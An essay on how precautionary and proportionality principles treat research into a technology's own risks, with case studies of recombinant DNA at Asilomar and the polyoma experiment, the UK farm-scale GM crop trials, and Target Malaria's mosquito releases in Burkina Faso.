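# How precautionary and proportionality principles treat research into a technology's own risks

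## The two principles, and why research on risks is a hard case for them

Under the precautionary principle, when an activity threatens serious harm, scientific uncertainty about that harm is no reason to delay protection against it. The principle began in German environmental policy of the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and governments have since written it into treaties on the climate, biodiversity and the sea. Proportionality is a legal test with much wider use, which limits what an authority may do in pursuit of a legitimate aim. A restriction must serve the aim and be the least restrictive means that works, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. European law applies the two principles together, so an authority may act before there is scientific proof, but its measures must be proportionate.

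Both principles are usually applied to products and pollutants, such as pesticides, hormones in beef or waste in the North Sea. They are harder to apply to research into how dangerous a technology is or how to make it safer (risk research, for short). Precautionary decisions need evidence, and risk research supplies much of it, but some of this research is itself dangerous. A virologist who wants to know whether an animal virus could start spreading among people may have to build a virus that does. A company that wants to know whether its AI model can break into computers has to let the model try. Molecular biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, climate scientists faced it later, and developers of the most capable AI models face it now.

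### Weak and strong precaution

The most familiar formulation of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When damage to the environment could be "serious or irreversible", states may not cite a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to prevent it. The rule is modest because it applies only above a threshold of harm, covers only cost-effective measures, and rules out only one reason for delay. A government that declines to act because action would be too expensive does not violate it.

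In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), a group that links science with the public interest, helped bring 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists to the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a stricter version of the precautionary principle. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, and it drops the words "serious or irreversible" and the reference to cost.

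The Rio wording is commonly called weak and the Wingspread wording strong. Weak precaution removes an excuse for inaction, while strong precaution requires proof of safety before an activity goes ahead. Rio's Principle 15 does not prevent a small risk experiment with reversible effects. Under the Wingspread wording, however, the scientist is the proponent of the activity and must first show that the experiment is harmless. If the experiment is meant to find out how harmful something is, the scientist would need that proof before doing the work that produces it.

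The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lies somewhere between these two, and it is much more specific than either about procedure. The Commission separates the decision whether to act, which it calls "eminently political", from the choice of measures. Nobody may invoke the principle on a bare suspicion: someone must have identified a possible harm, and a scientific evaluation must have failed to settle how large the risk is. If the authority then decides to act, its measures should meet six conditions:

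- They are proportional to the level of protection that the authority has chosen.
- They do not discriminate, so that comparable situations get comparable treatment.
- They are consistent with measures already in force in similar areas where the data are complete.
- They rest on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. The comparison is wider than economics, and health outweighs money.
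- They stay open to review in the light of new scientific data.
- They can assign responsibility for producing the evidence that a fuller risk assessment needs.

The last two conditions make a precautionary measure provisional and give a named party the job of working on the question whose answer would end it. The Commission is more cautious than the Wingspread group about who that party should be. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, legislators treat a substance as hazardous until the business that wants to sell it has done the scientific work. The Commission accepts that a precautionary measure may shift the burden in the same way elsewhere, but only case by case. It also says that as long as nobody can evaluate the risk to health with sufficient certainty, the legislator may not authorise the substance, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". Without that exception, a system of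 prior approval could make approval impossible, since no one could lawfully run the tests it depends on.

### Proportionality, with an example

Suppose factory workers who use a certain solvent fall ill more often than their colleagues, nobody knows why, and a regulator proposes to ban the solvent. The ban is *suitable* if it can reduce the illness at all. It fails this test if the workers breathe in far more of the same vapour from a glue that stays legal. The ban is *necessary* if nothing milder gives the same protection. If extractor hoods would reduce exposure just as much, the regulator has to require hoods instead. A ban that passes both tests must also be *balanced*, meaning that the protection must justify the ban's drawbacks. The protection might not justify them if hospitals need the solvent to sterilise instruments and have no substitute.

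The Communication has counterparts to all of this. The European Commission wants authorities to consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits, and it observes that a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and sometimes be the only possible response. World trade law has a more precise version of the necessity step, in a footnote to Article 5.6 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), which governs the rules that states make to keep pests, diseases and contaminants out of traded food, animals and plants. A measure is too restrictive only if another measure is reasonably available, achieves the state's chosen level of protection, and is significantly less restrictive to trade. The complaining state has to prove all three, according to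 *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a training module by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body.

The necessity step depends on the "chosen level of protection". The Commission insists that precautionary measures must not aim at zero risk. But the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, held in a case about Australian restrictions on salmon that a state may aim at zero once there is evidence of an identifiable risk, as UNCTAD reports. If the regulator of the solvent aims at zero, hoods will never be as good as a ban, so the necessity step cannot rule out a ban. Necessity constrains an authority only if the authority has said how much risk it will accept. For a laboratory, that level largely determines whether an experiment can go ahead. A ministry that tolerates no risk from an experiment will always find that a ban is the least restrictive means available,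 while one that tolerates a small risk has to consider containment (physical or digital barriers around the work), smaller experiments, and licences with conditions.

### The duty to find out

European and international law tie precaution to research. The European Commission lists funding a research programme, along with bans and warnings, among the measures that the precautionary principle can lead to. It also wants research to continue for as long as a precautionary measure is in force.

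Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement makes this a binding duty. A state normally needs sufficient scientific evidence for its food and quarantine rules. Where the evidence is insufficient, it may "provisionally adopt" a measure based on the information it has, but it must then seek the further evidence needed for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Appellate Body reads these conditions as four requirements, and a measure that fails any one of them loses the protection of Article 5.7.

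The duty to look for more information has decided a trade dispute. The WTO's *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products* records a 1997 complaint by the United States that Japan barred each variety of certain products until tests had shown that a quarantine treatment worked on that variety, even if it had already worked on other varieties of the same product. Japan relied on Article 5.7 and had collected some information. In a passage that UNCTAD quotes, the Appellate Body agreed that the article prescribes no particular results or method of collection, but it required the information to be germane to the risk assessment. Japan's information did not address the core issue, which was whether differences between varieties change how well the treatment works, so Japan lost the point. To satisfy the duty, research must address the doubt used to justify the restriction.

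There is no fixed deadline, and a reasonable time depends, among other things, on how hard the information is to get, so a provisional measure can last for years if the science is slow. The Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays. A state also cannot avoid the article's conditions by appealing to precaution in general. The European Communities had classed their ban on hormone-treated beef as final, so they could not use Article 5.7, and the Appellate Body refused to let a free-standing precautionary principle override the requirement of a risk assessment. In a later dispute over apples, again with Japan as the defendant, it held that Article 5.7 is available only where the evidence is too limited for an adequate risk assessment, so the special permission ends once such an assessment becomes possible.

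Article 5.7 binds states that restrict trade in food, animals and plants, not people who halt experiments. But its reasoning can be extended to them, since it implies that anyone who restricts something on thin evidence has a duty to try to improve that evidence. When the restricted activity is the research itself, the restriction conflicts with that duty, and neither the Communication nor Article 5.7 contains a rule for which should take priority. Lawyers have seldom had to address this conflict. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety* (Davies and Vinders, 2025) calls research "the precautionary choice par excellence" and states that nobody has ever tried to restrict it on precautionary grounds.

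### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". He largely accepts the weak version, which says that regulators should not need certainty of harm before they act. But regulation, inaction and every step in between create risks, so a principle that forbids creating unproven risks forbids every option. A regulator who blocks a new drug exposes patients to the disease it might have treated, and one who approves it exposes them to the side effects. In *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter statement of the argument published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein attributes the problem to two features of strong versions, that they reverse the burden of proof and that they are not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

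Sunstein uses psychology to explain why so many people still feel that the precautionary principle guides them. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, tend to believe that nature is benign, fear whatever comes readily to mind, focus on how bad an outcome is and neglect how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Because they miss some of the risks, the principle seems to favor one course of action. The same tendencies would probably affect how people judge risk research. A laboratory leak is vivid and happens in a particular place, whereas the harm from never having studied a hazard is spread over the future, and few people will trace it back to a cancelled experiment.

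Two philosophers have tried to save a version of the precautionary principle with real content. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, he confines it to decisions that meet three conditions from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options include outcomes they could not accept. He also counts only realistic threats. Within those limits, people can use the rule to choose between options, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes.

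*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his core principle fits people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It also denies that precautionary principles can be placed on a common scale of strength. If that is right, "weak" and "strong" are only rough labels. Gardiner's conditions also raise a more practical worry for risk research, because they require a cautious option whose worst outcome is tolerable. A ban on research often doesn't meet this requirement, since the hazard may exist whether or not anyone studies it.

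Daniel Steel's reply, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, builds proportionality into the principle itself.

Steel makes consistency a condition of any precautionary measure: the standard of evidence and harm that justifies the measure must not also rule it out. Among the measures that pass, he prefers the one that achieves its aim with the least burden. Suppose a ministry halts an experiment because it could plausibly lead to catastrophe. The ministry then has to ask whether ignorance could just as plausibly lead to one. If not, the halt stands. If so, the standard rules out both the halt and the experiment as first proposed, and the ministry has to demand better evidence of harm or look for a third option, such as a smaller or better contained experiment. This is a real answer to Sunstein, though it relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides what is plausible.

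The dispute continues in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025), which takes up the philosopher Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle has problems when stated precisely.

### Four ways in which studying a risk can cause harm

The simplest way research can cause harm is through an accident. Something escapes from the experiment, or an effect meant to stay inside the laboratory occurs outside it. The size of the harm depends on what the researchers made or released, and hardly at all on what they learnt. Better containment and staged testing can both reduce it. In staged testing, researchers move to larger and more open trials only after smaller ones have gone well.

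Containment does not protect against an information hazard, the risk that someone will use true findings to cause harm. The danger lies in the published result, even when the experiment goes as planned. Secrecy reduces this danger, but it also keeps regulators and other scientists from using the findings to make better decisions.

Research can also make deployment easier. Davies and Vinders describe the slippery-slope argument that people and institutions become committed to a technique while studying it and later find it hard to stop. They also give the counter-argument that research makes ill-informed deployment less likely. Both claims are about politics and are hard to quantify. In their view, proportionality still applies, so an authority should first ask whether safeguards short of a research ban could manage the political risk.

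Lastly, people can pass off development as risk research, and any rule that exempts research gives them a reason to. A firm that may handle a substance only "for test purposes" can spend years perfecting its product and call it testing. The question the Appellate Body asked about Japan's studies is useful here too. If no result could bear on whether the technology is safe, or on how to make it safer, the work probably isn't risk research. Some cases are harder to classify because the same experiment may both improve a product and reveal its dangers.

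### What a test is worth

According to Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, the core idea of precaution is that it is sometimes appropriate to act rather than wait for more information. Decision theory can help determine when, using the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. A small example shows how much danger a test may carry.

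A regulator has to approve or ban a technology that is dangerous with probability 0.08. Approval yields +10 if the technology is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. A ban yields 0. The expected value of approval is

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2,

so a regulator who goes by expected value approves, though only just. Now add a perfect test. If the technology proves safe, the regulator approves it and gains 10. If it proves dangerous, the regulator bans it and gets 0. Before the result is in, this plan is worth

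0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 9.2.

The test has raised the value of the decision from 1.2 to 9.2, so it is worth 8.

Suppose next that the test can cause an accident with a loss of 1,000, ten times the loss from approving a dangerous technology. If the accident has probability *q*, its expected loss is 1,000*q*. The test is worth running only when that is less than 8, which means the probability of an accident must be below 0.8%.

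Real tests miss some dangers. Suppose this one catches 75% of them and raises no false alarms. The probability that the technology is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, for an expected loss of 2. The plan is then worth 7.2 and the test is worth 6. Because the less accurate test is worth less, the limit on acceptable accident risk falls to 0.6%.

The value of a test also depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous. If that probability were 0.001, even a perfect test would save only 0.1 on average, and the limit would drop to 0.01%. If it were 0.2, approval would be worth −12, so the regulator would ban the technology. A perfect test would then be worth 8 again, because it could lead the regulator to lift the ban on a technology that is probably safe, so research under a moratorium can be as valuable as research before an approval.

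These calculations need an accident probability accurate to a fraction of a percent, often for an experiment nobody has run. What a regulator should do without one is an open problem. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, an essay on risks with unknown probabilities, Sunstein (2024) calls the closing paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

Much of maximin's appeal is that it needs no probabilities. In the example, the worst outcome is 0 for a ban, −100 for approval and −1,000 for the test. Under maximin, the regulator therefore bans the technology and forbids the test, whether the chance of an accident is one in ten or one in a billion. Even a perfect test that could never go wrong would be worth nothing under this rule, because its worst outcome is a ban, with the same value of 0 that the regulator can get without testing. But if not testing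 could lead to a loss of 2,000 that the test would prevent, maximin would require the test even if an accident were almost certain. This illustrates Sunstein's objection that what the rule recommends depends on which worst cases are considered.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views between the two rules, which give extra weight to bad outcomes but still consider the others. A crude way to do that here is to count every loss double. Approval is then worth −6.8, so the regulator would ban the technology. A perfect test is worth 9.2 and an accident counts as a loss of 2,000, so the limit becomes 9.2/2,000, or 0.46%. This is stricter than 0.8%, but a careful laboratory might still meet it.

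None of these allowances applies to a test that cannot change the decision. In the example, approval beats a ban as long as the probability of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. A poor test might sound the alarm for half of all dangerous technologies and 45% of safe ones. An alarm would then raise the probability of danger only from 8% to 8.8%, so the regulator would approve with or without one. The test provides real information but is worth exactly 0, so by expected value even the smallest accident risk is too much. An excellent test is also worth 0 if the regulator has already decided to approve, or to ban, whatever the result.

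## Recombinant DNA and the experiment that tested the fear of it

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and splice a fragment into a vector, usually a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). They then put the vector into *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a bacterium carrying a potentially harmful gene got there.

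In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

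### The 1974 letter and Asilomar

In July 1974 Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The second would join DNA from tumour or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to splice in ordinary animal DNA. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a body to oversee experiments on the hazards.

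The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The "or" proved important because it meant that either better knowledge or better containment could end the halt. The most direct way to get that knowledge was to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria and see what it did to animals, but the halt covered that experiment.

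The conference that the letter proposed met at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. It had 155 participants, including 21 journalists, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. Most of the others were scientists, and many were doing recombinant DNA research or planning to. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the open letter, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history by Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975.

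On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked participants to vote on whether to end the pause and let work proceed with safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. A few hours later, four or five people voted against the full statement, including James Watson, who had helped launch the pause and now wanted it lifted without detailed restrictions.

In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, which is close to a proportionality test. They expected to start with strict standards and adjust them as knowledge improved. They described four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with air locks and showers. To these they added biological containment, the use of bacteria and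 vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that even a spilled culture would probably die.

Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Experiments that put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria had been deferred, but scientists could now do them at the second-highest level of containment if they used a weakened host and vector.

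Berg and colleagues wrote that they knew nothing about whether bacteria or phages carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals, and very little about whether the DNA could do so by itself. They wanted answers before anyone used the technique on a large scale. Containment had therefore allowed research to resume before anyone had answered the question that prompted the halt.

### The NIH guidelines

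NIH used the Asilomar statement as interim rules and issued its own guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind built for the most dangerous microbes. Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, all based on K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and that does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK2 required that a cloned fragment have no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside laboratory conditions. At that rate, a flask of a billion bacteria would still leave about ten survivors, which is one reason the riskier experiments also needed physical barriers.

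In the reasons he gave with NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), Fredrickson applied something like proportionality without using the word. Some commentators wanted to merge the P1 and P2 containment levels, but he refused because merging them would have made the standards too strict for some experiments and might have made them too weak for others. The accompanying draft environmental impact statement covered alternatives that included taking no action, funding no recombinant DNA work, and reviewing each project separately. In the same document, NIH admitted that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", since there was hardly any experience to go on.

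At first, the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, but a company paying for its own experiments could ignore the rules.

NIH applied all of this to risk research too. It accepted responsibility for finding out whether foreign genes could make a bacterium or vector harmful, and it said that experiments on that question would take place under maximum containment. That choice is understandable for experiments designed to look for harm, but it meant that the experiments most useful for revising the guidelines needed the scarcest laboratories.

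### The polyoma experiment

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested whether a bacterium carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with that virus. If it could, gut bacteria might become a new way for cancer viruses to spread.

The team chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Mice catch it easily, so they were a good test of whether the bacteria could pass on an infection. Doctors had never linked the virus to human disease, which made it much safer for the staff than SV40. SV40 had already reached people through contaminated polio vaccine, although follow-up had found no sign of extra cancers. For the host, the team used a weakened derivative of K-12 that met the EK2 standard and could survive only with chemicals not found in nature.

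The experiment required a P4 laboratory, and in 1976 NIH had none ready. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described two new P4 facilities as "almost ready". One was a trailer behind barbed wire at NIH's campus in Bethesda, where tests with animal tumour viruses were due to begin that summer. NIH was also converting old germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland.

On 31 May 1977 a lawsuit was filed in federal court on behalf of an infant living in Frederick to stop the Fort Detrick experiment. In July the two sides agreed that no such experiment would take place there until NIH had finished its environmental impact statement, which became final in November. Judge Smith (1978), in *Mack v. Califano*, then refused the injunction. He found no substantial risk because the bacteria were unlikely to escape from a P4 laboratory and would die if they did, and because the virus had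 never been implicated in human disease. He also weighed the harm of delay, because an injunction would hold back important scientific information.

The ruling depended heavily on who bore the burden of proof. Smith denied the injunction partly because none of the plaintiff's affidavits established that the experiment was likely to cause harm. Under the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, NIH would have borne that burden, and it had good arguments about containment but did not yet know whether the bacteria could infect an animal.

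Rowe, Martin and colleagues published their results in *Science* in 1979. They had fed living bacteria carrying the viral DNA to some mice and injected them into others, and had also tested purified DNA and phages. Bacteria with a single copy of the viral genome infected no mice by either route, and neither did the purified plasmid with a single copy. When the team cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid, it could infect mice again. This control showed that the DNA was still intact after being carried in the bacteria, but could not start an infection while it was spliced into the plasmid.

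The exception was phages carrying two copies of the genome joined head to tail, which infected some mice when injected. An animal cell can recombine two such copies and release one complete ring of viral DNA, which is much harder with a single interrupted copy. But these phages still infected mice far less readily than polyoma virus did. The researchers concluded that cloning the viral DNA in K-12 had made it less dangerous than the virus it came from.

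### What the mice could not show

Critics objected in 1979 that the experiments had not assessed all the risks, and they had a point. A working group at Asilomar had named three ways in which bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms might do harm. The foreign gene could make a toxic product inside the bacterium. It could make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places. Or the DNA could get into the cells of an animal or plant and change them. The polyoma experiment was a strong test of the last possibility, but researchers learned little from it about the other two. For example, a bacterium that made a hormone in someone's gut could be harmful without infecting any cells.

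The experiment also used bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory, which are a poor guide to how a hardier strain would behave. It tested one mouse virus, so its results can't be assumed to hold for every virus. The phages with two copies of the viral DNA further complicated the result, since they showed that cloned viral DNA could infect an animal under some conditions.

Defenders could answer that the cloned DNA should be compared with the virus itself. A laboratory that works on polyoma already has the virus, which infects mice very efficiently. If the cloned DNA is much less infectious, cloning adds little danger, and rules that treat the clone more strictly than the virus are hard to justify. This argument seems right for infection by viruses like polyoma, but it does not apply to toxins or hormones, where there may be no natural organism to compare with, so the case for relaxing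 the rules on those needed other evidence.

### Relaxing the rules

Much of that other evidence came first. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, considered whether K-12 could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, and specialists came to reject the idea that this was a serious hazard. During the Fort Detrick lawsuit, the American Society for Microbiology told the court that the guidelines were stricter than necessary. Laboratories had also worked with recombinant DNA for several years without a known injury, although this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the work was done under strict containment.

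Fredrickson dates the first substantive relaxation of the guidelines to the end of 1978. NIH issued a major revision that December and then amended the guidelines roughly every three months for some years. The polyoma papers came out in 1979. NIH may well have known the results earlier, since its own scientists had produced them, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the first big change to the mouse experiments. The results more plausibly helped justify the later amendments.

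That makes the experiment somewhat less valuable, but not worthless. If the bacteria had readily given mice polyoma, NIH would have found it very hard to keep relaxing the rules for viral DNA, and might have had to reverse changes it had already made. Unlike a few uneventful years in well-contained laboratories, the experiment could have weakened the case for looser rules.

### Was the caution proportionate?

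The halt fits both principles well. It lasted a little over seven months and covered two classes of experiment, while most of molecular biology carried on. The scientists who called for it said what would end it and asked for research into the hazards at the same time, much as Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement would later require of states that restrict trade. A milder measure might have worked, but the weakened bacteria that later made one possible did not exist in 1974. The main weakness was that the scientists who judged the risk acceptable were largely the ones who wanted to do the work, and people outside the laboratories had no vote.

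The guidelines are harder to judge. Fredrickson writes that the experiments banned as potentially hazardous "were the ones from which the answers ultimately would have to come". For polyoma, the guidelines replaced the ban with a very demanding condition. The participants at Asilomar would have allowed this kind of work in a weakened host at the second-highest level of containment. The polyoma team also used a weakened host but had to work at the highest level, so it had to wait for a laboratory. The lawsuit then kept the Fort Detrick work on hold into 1978, more than three years after the letter requesting evidence about the hazards.

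Part of that time went into developing and certifying the weakened bacteria, which made every later experiment safer. The legal delay also had a purpose, because people in Frederick had a reasonable claim to see the risks assessed before NIH ran the experiment near their homes. NIH had issued the guidelines, however, before completing an environmental review, because it thought an escape was more likely without any rules in place.

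The insistence on P4 is the hardest part to defend. The experiment put a mouse virus never linked to human disease into bacteria that could not live outdoors, so the second-highest containment level would probably have protected people about as well. NIH could not be sure of that in 1976, and a mistake might have been serious. But it could have built or set aside a P4 laboratory for risk experiments as soon as Berg's committee asked for them in 1974. The same strict containment would then have delayed the work much less, and NIH could have had the mouse results when it first rewrote the rules.

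## Genetically modified crops and mosquitoes, tested in stages

The polyoma experiment could stay in a sealed laboratory because it tested whether bacteria could infect a mouse. To learn how a genetically modified crop affects the insects and birds on a farm, researchers eventually have to plant it outdoors, and European law controls the steps they take before doing so.

### The step-by-step rule

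*Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) governs the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment, whether for an experiment or for sale. Its first article invokes the precautionary principle. Recital 24 adds a "step by step" principle, under which developers gradually loosen containment and enlarge their releases. They may take the next step "only if evaluation of the earlier steps" indicates that human health and the environment will be protected. A crop might move from a laboratory to a greenhouse, then to a small plot, then to fields in several regions.

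Each experimental release needs consent, so a developer cannot move to the next stage on its own judgment. If someone releases a GMO without authorisation, the member state must end the release, take remedial action if necessary, and inform its public, the European Commission and the other member states.

Recital 25 makes risk research a condition of approval, whereas the Commission's exception for "test purposes" only allows testing. Under the recital, a GMO cannot be considered for the market until it has had satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect. But recital 23 describes releases at the research stage as, in most cases, a necessary step in developing new products, so the same field trial is often both risk research and product development.

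Staging is a sensible way to apply proportionality, because a regulator who is unsure about a crop can allow a small trial instead of choosing between a ban and full approval. The principle does not specify how good the results of one stage must be before the next can start, so regulators have to choose a level of protection, as they do for the necessity test. It also assumes that a small trial is a reasonable guide to a larger one and that people can stop if the results are bad, which are both fairly safe assumptions for a field of beet.

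### The Farm Scale Evaluations

In the late 1990s, several herbicide-tolerant GM crops were close to commercial planting in the United Kingdom. They had cleared most of the regulatory hurdles, according to *An introduction to the Farm‐Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide‐tolerant crops* (Firbank, Heard and colleagues, 2003). Farmers can spray these crops with a herbicide that kills the weeds but not the crop. Farmland birds and other wildlife depend on the weeds, and the worry was that more thorough weed control could reduce their food supply.

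In 1998 the government set up a large trial programme with SCIMAC, a cross-industry group representing the supply chain for these crops. The industry held back commercial planting while the trials ran. The scientists who conducted the trials answered to an independent scientific subcommittee, according to *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK*. This made the judgment of risk more independent than it had been at Asilomar.

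The trials covered beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape. *On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (2003) gives 60 to 70 sites for each crop, about 240 to 280 in all, begun over three years from 2000. Farmers split each field, sowing a GM variety on one part and a conventional one on the other. Both parts had the same weather, much the same soil and the same farmer, so the researchers could attribute a consistent difference between them to the crop and its management. The design is weaker for insects that fly easily between the two parts, because their movement tends to hide a difference.

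Researchers recorded the weeds and the invertebrates. Hawes, Haughton and colleagues (2003), in *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes*, analysed the invertebrates by trophic group, or place in the food web. The grouping matters because the feared harm was that fewer weeds would feed fewer plant-eaters, and so fewer of the animals that eat them. *Crop management and agronomic context of the Farm Scale Evaluations* (Champion, May and colleagues, 2003) describes how farmers managed the crops, which readers need to know to judge whether the two halves of a field represented real farming.

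The first results appeared in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in October 2003 and confirmed part of the worry. According to a Science Media Centre press release reproduced in GMWatch's *GM crops harmful to wildlife / Farm Scale Evaluations published* (2003), managing GM crops affected biodiversity significantly differently from managing conventional ones, and weeds among the crops were very important to wildlife in and around the fields. SCRI, a Scottish crop research institute that took part, said the results for spring-sown crops were clear, provided farmers used the technology as the companies had recommended.

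The campaigners' headline went beyond what the trials could show. The researchers had said that they were studying one environmental risk of one trait in one farming system, and had warned against extrapolating to others. They compared two packages of seed and herbicide, so they could not separate the effect of genetic modification from that of the spraying. A conventionally bred crop that tolerated the same herbicide might have had the same effect on weeds. This is only a partial defence of the GM crops, because the reason to buy them was that they could be sprayed with that herbicide.

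Another drawback of comparing packages is that a GM crop will look good for wildlife if farmers treat the conventional half with something harsher, and the comparison goes out of date if they later have to stop using that product. The trials compared two ways of farming at the time, so their results give a regulator the information it needs only as long as both remain available.

Even so, the evaluations are a good example of worthwhile risk research. The crops were close enough to approval that the results could affect a real decision. Any damage would have been limited to a few hundred sites and mostly reversible, since a farmer can plough up a crop and let the weeds return. The main drawbacks were the expense and several years of delay for the companies. Strong precaution would have ruled out the trials, and people would still be arguing about the weeds without data.

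The case also shows a weakness of testing in stages. Earlier stages can only reveal harms that someone thought to look for, and these crops had passed most of the approval process before anyone had measured this effect at the scale of a farm.

### From sterile males to gene drive

Target Malaria is a research consortium that aims to reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes in Africa. Imperial College London leads it, and the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy are its main funders. Its long-term aim is a gene drive, a genetic change that mosquitoes pass to nearly all their offspring. A gene normally has a 50% chance of being inherited. In The Conversation's *Genetically modified mosquitoes and malaria in Africa*, Abdoulaye Diabaté, who leads the work in Burkina Faso, puts the chance with a drive at more than 99%.

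Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population are modified, that mosquitoes mate at random, and that carriers are as healthy as the rest. Without a gene drive, the share stays at about 1%. If a drive causes mosquitoes with one modified copy to pass it to 99% of their offspring, the share nearly doubles each generation at first and exceeds 90% after eight generations. A drive that makes females sterile would spread more slowly because some carriers leave no offspring. Mosquitoes may also evolve resistance to it.

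The consortium planned to approach this in stages, with a gene drive coming last. On 1 July 2019 its team in Burkina Faso carried out Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes, which the team describes in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The mosquitoes were sterile males, so they could not pass on the modification. Diabaté says the release was meant to inform later phases, not to control malaria. The second stage was a "male bias" strain, which fathers almost only sons and has no gene drive. Males don't transmit malaria, and without a drive nothing pushes the modification through the wild population.

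Laboratory work on the drive ran alongside the releases. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* reports that researchers begin with small cages, move to larger indoor enclosures that imitate natural conditions, and use mathematical models to predict how a modification might spread. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes two cage experiments. In the first, a drive that sterilises females controlled mosquito populations in large cages over a year. In December 2025, the programme reported that a second drive, which also produces far more males than females, had eliminated caged populations.

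### The release and the halt in Burkina Faso

In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies authorised the release of male-bias mosquitoes, and a health research ethics committee approved it. The communities at the field sites had also agreed, according to Target Malaria (2025). On 11 August the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later judicial police raided the research institute in Bobo-Dioulasso that hosted the project. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that they sealed offices and laboratories and searched the staff for mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the research ministry ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes in the insectary, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

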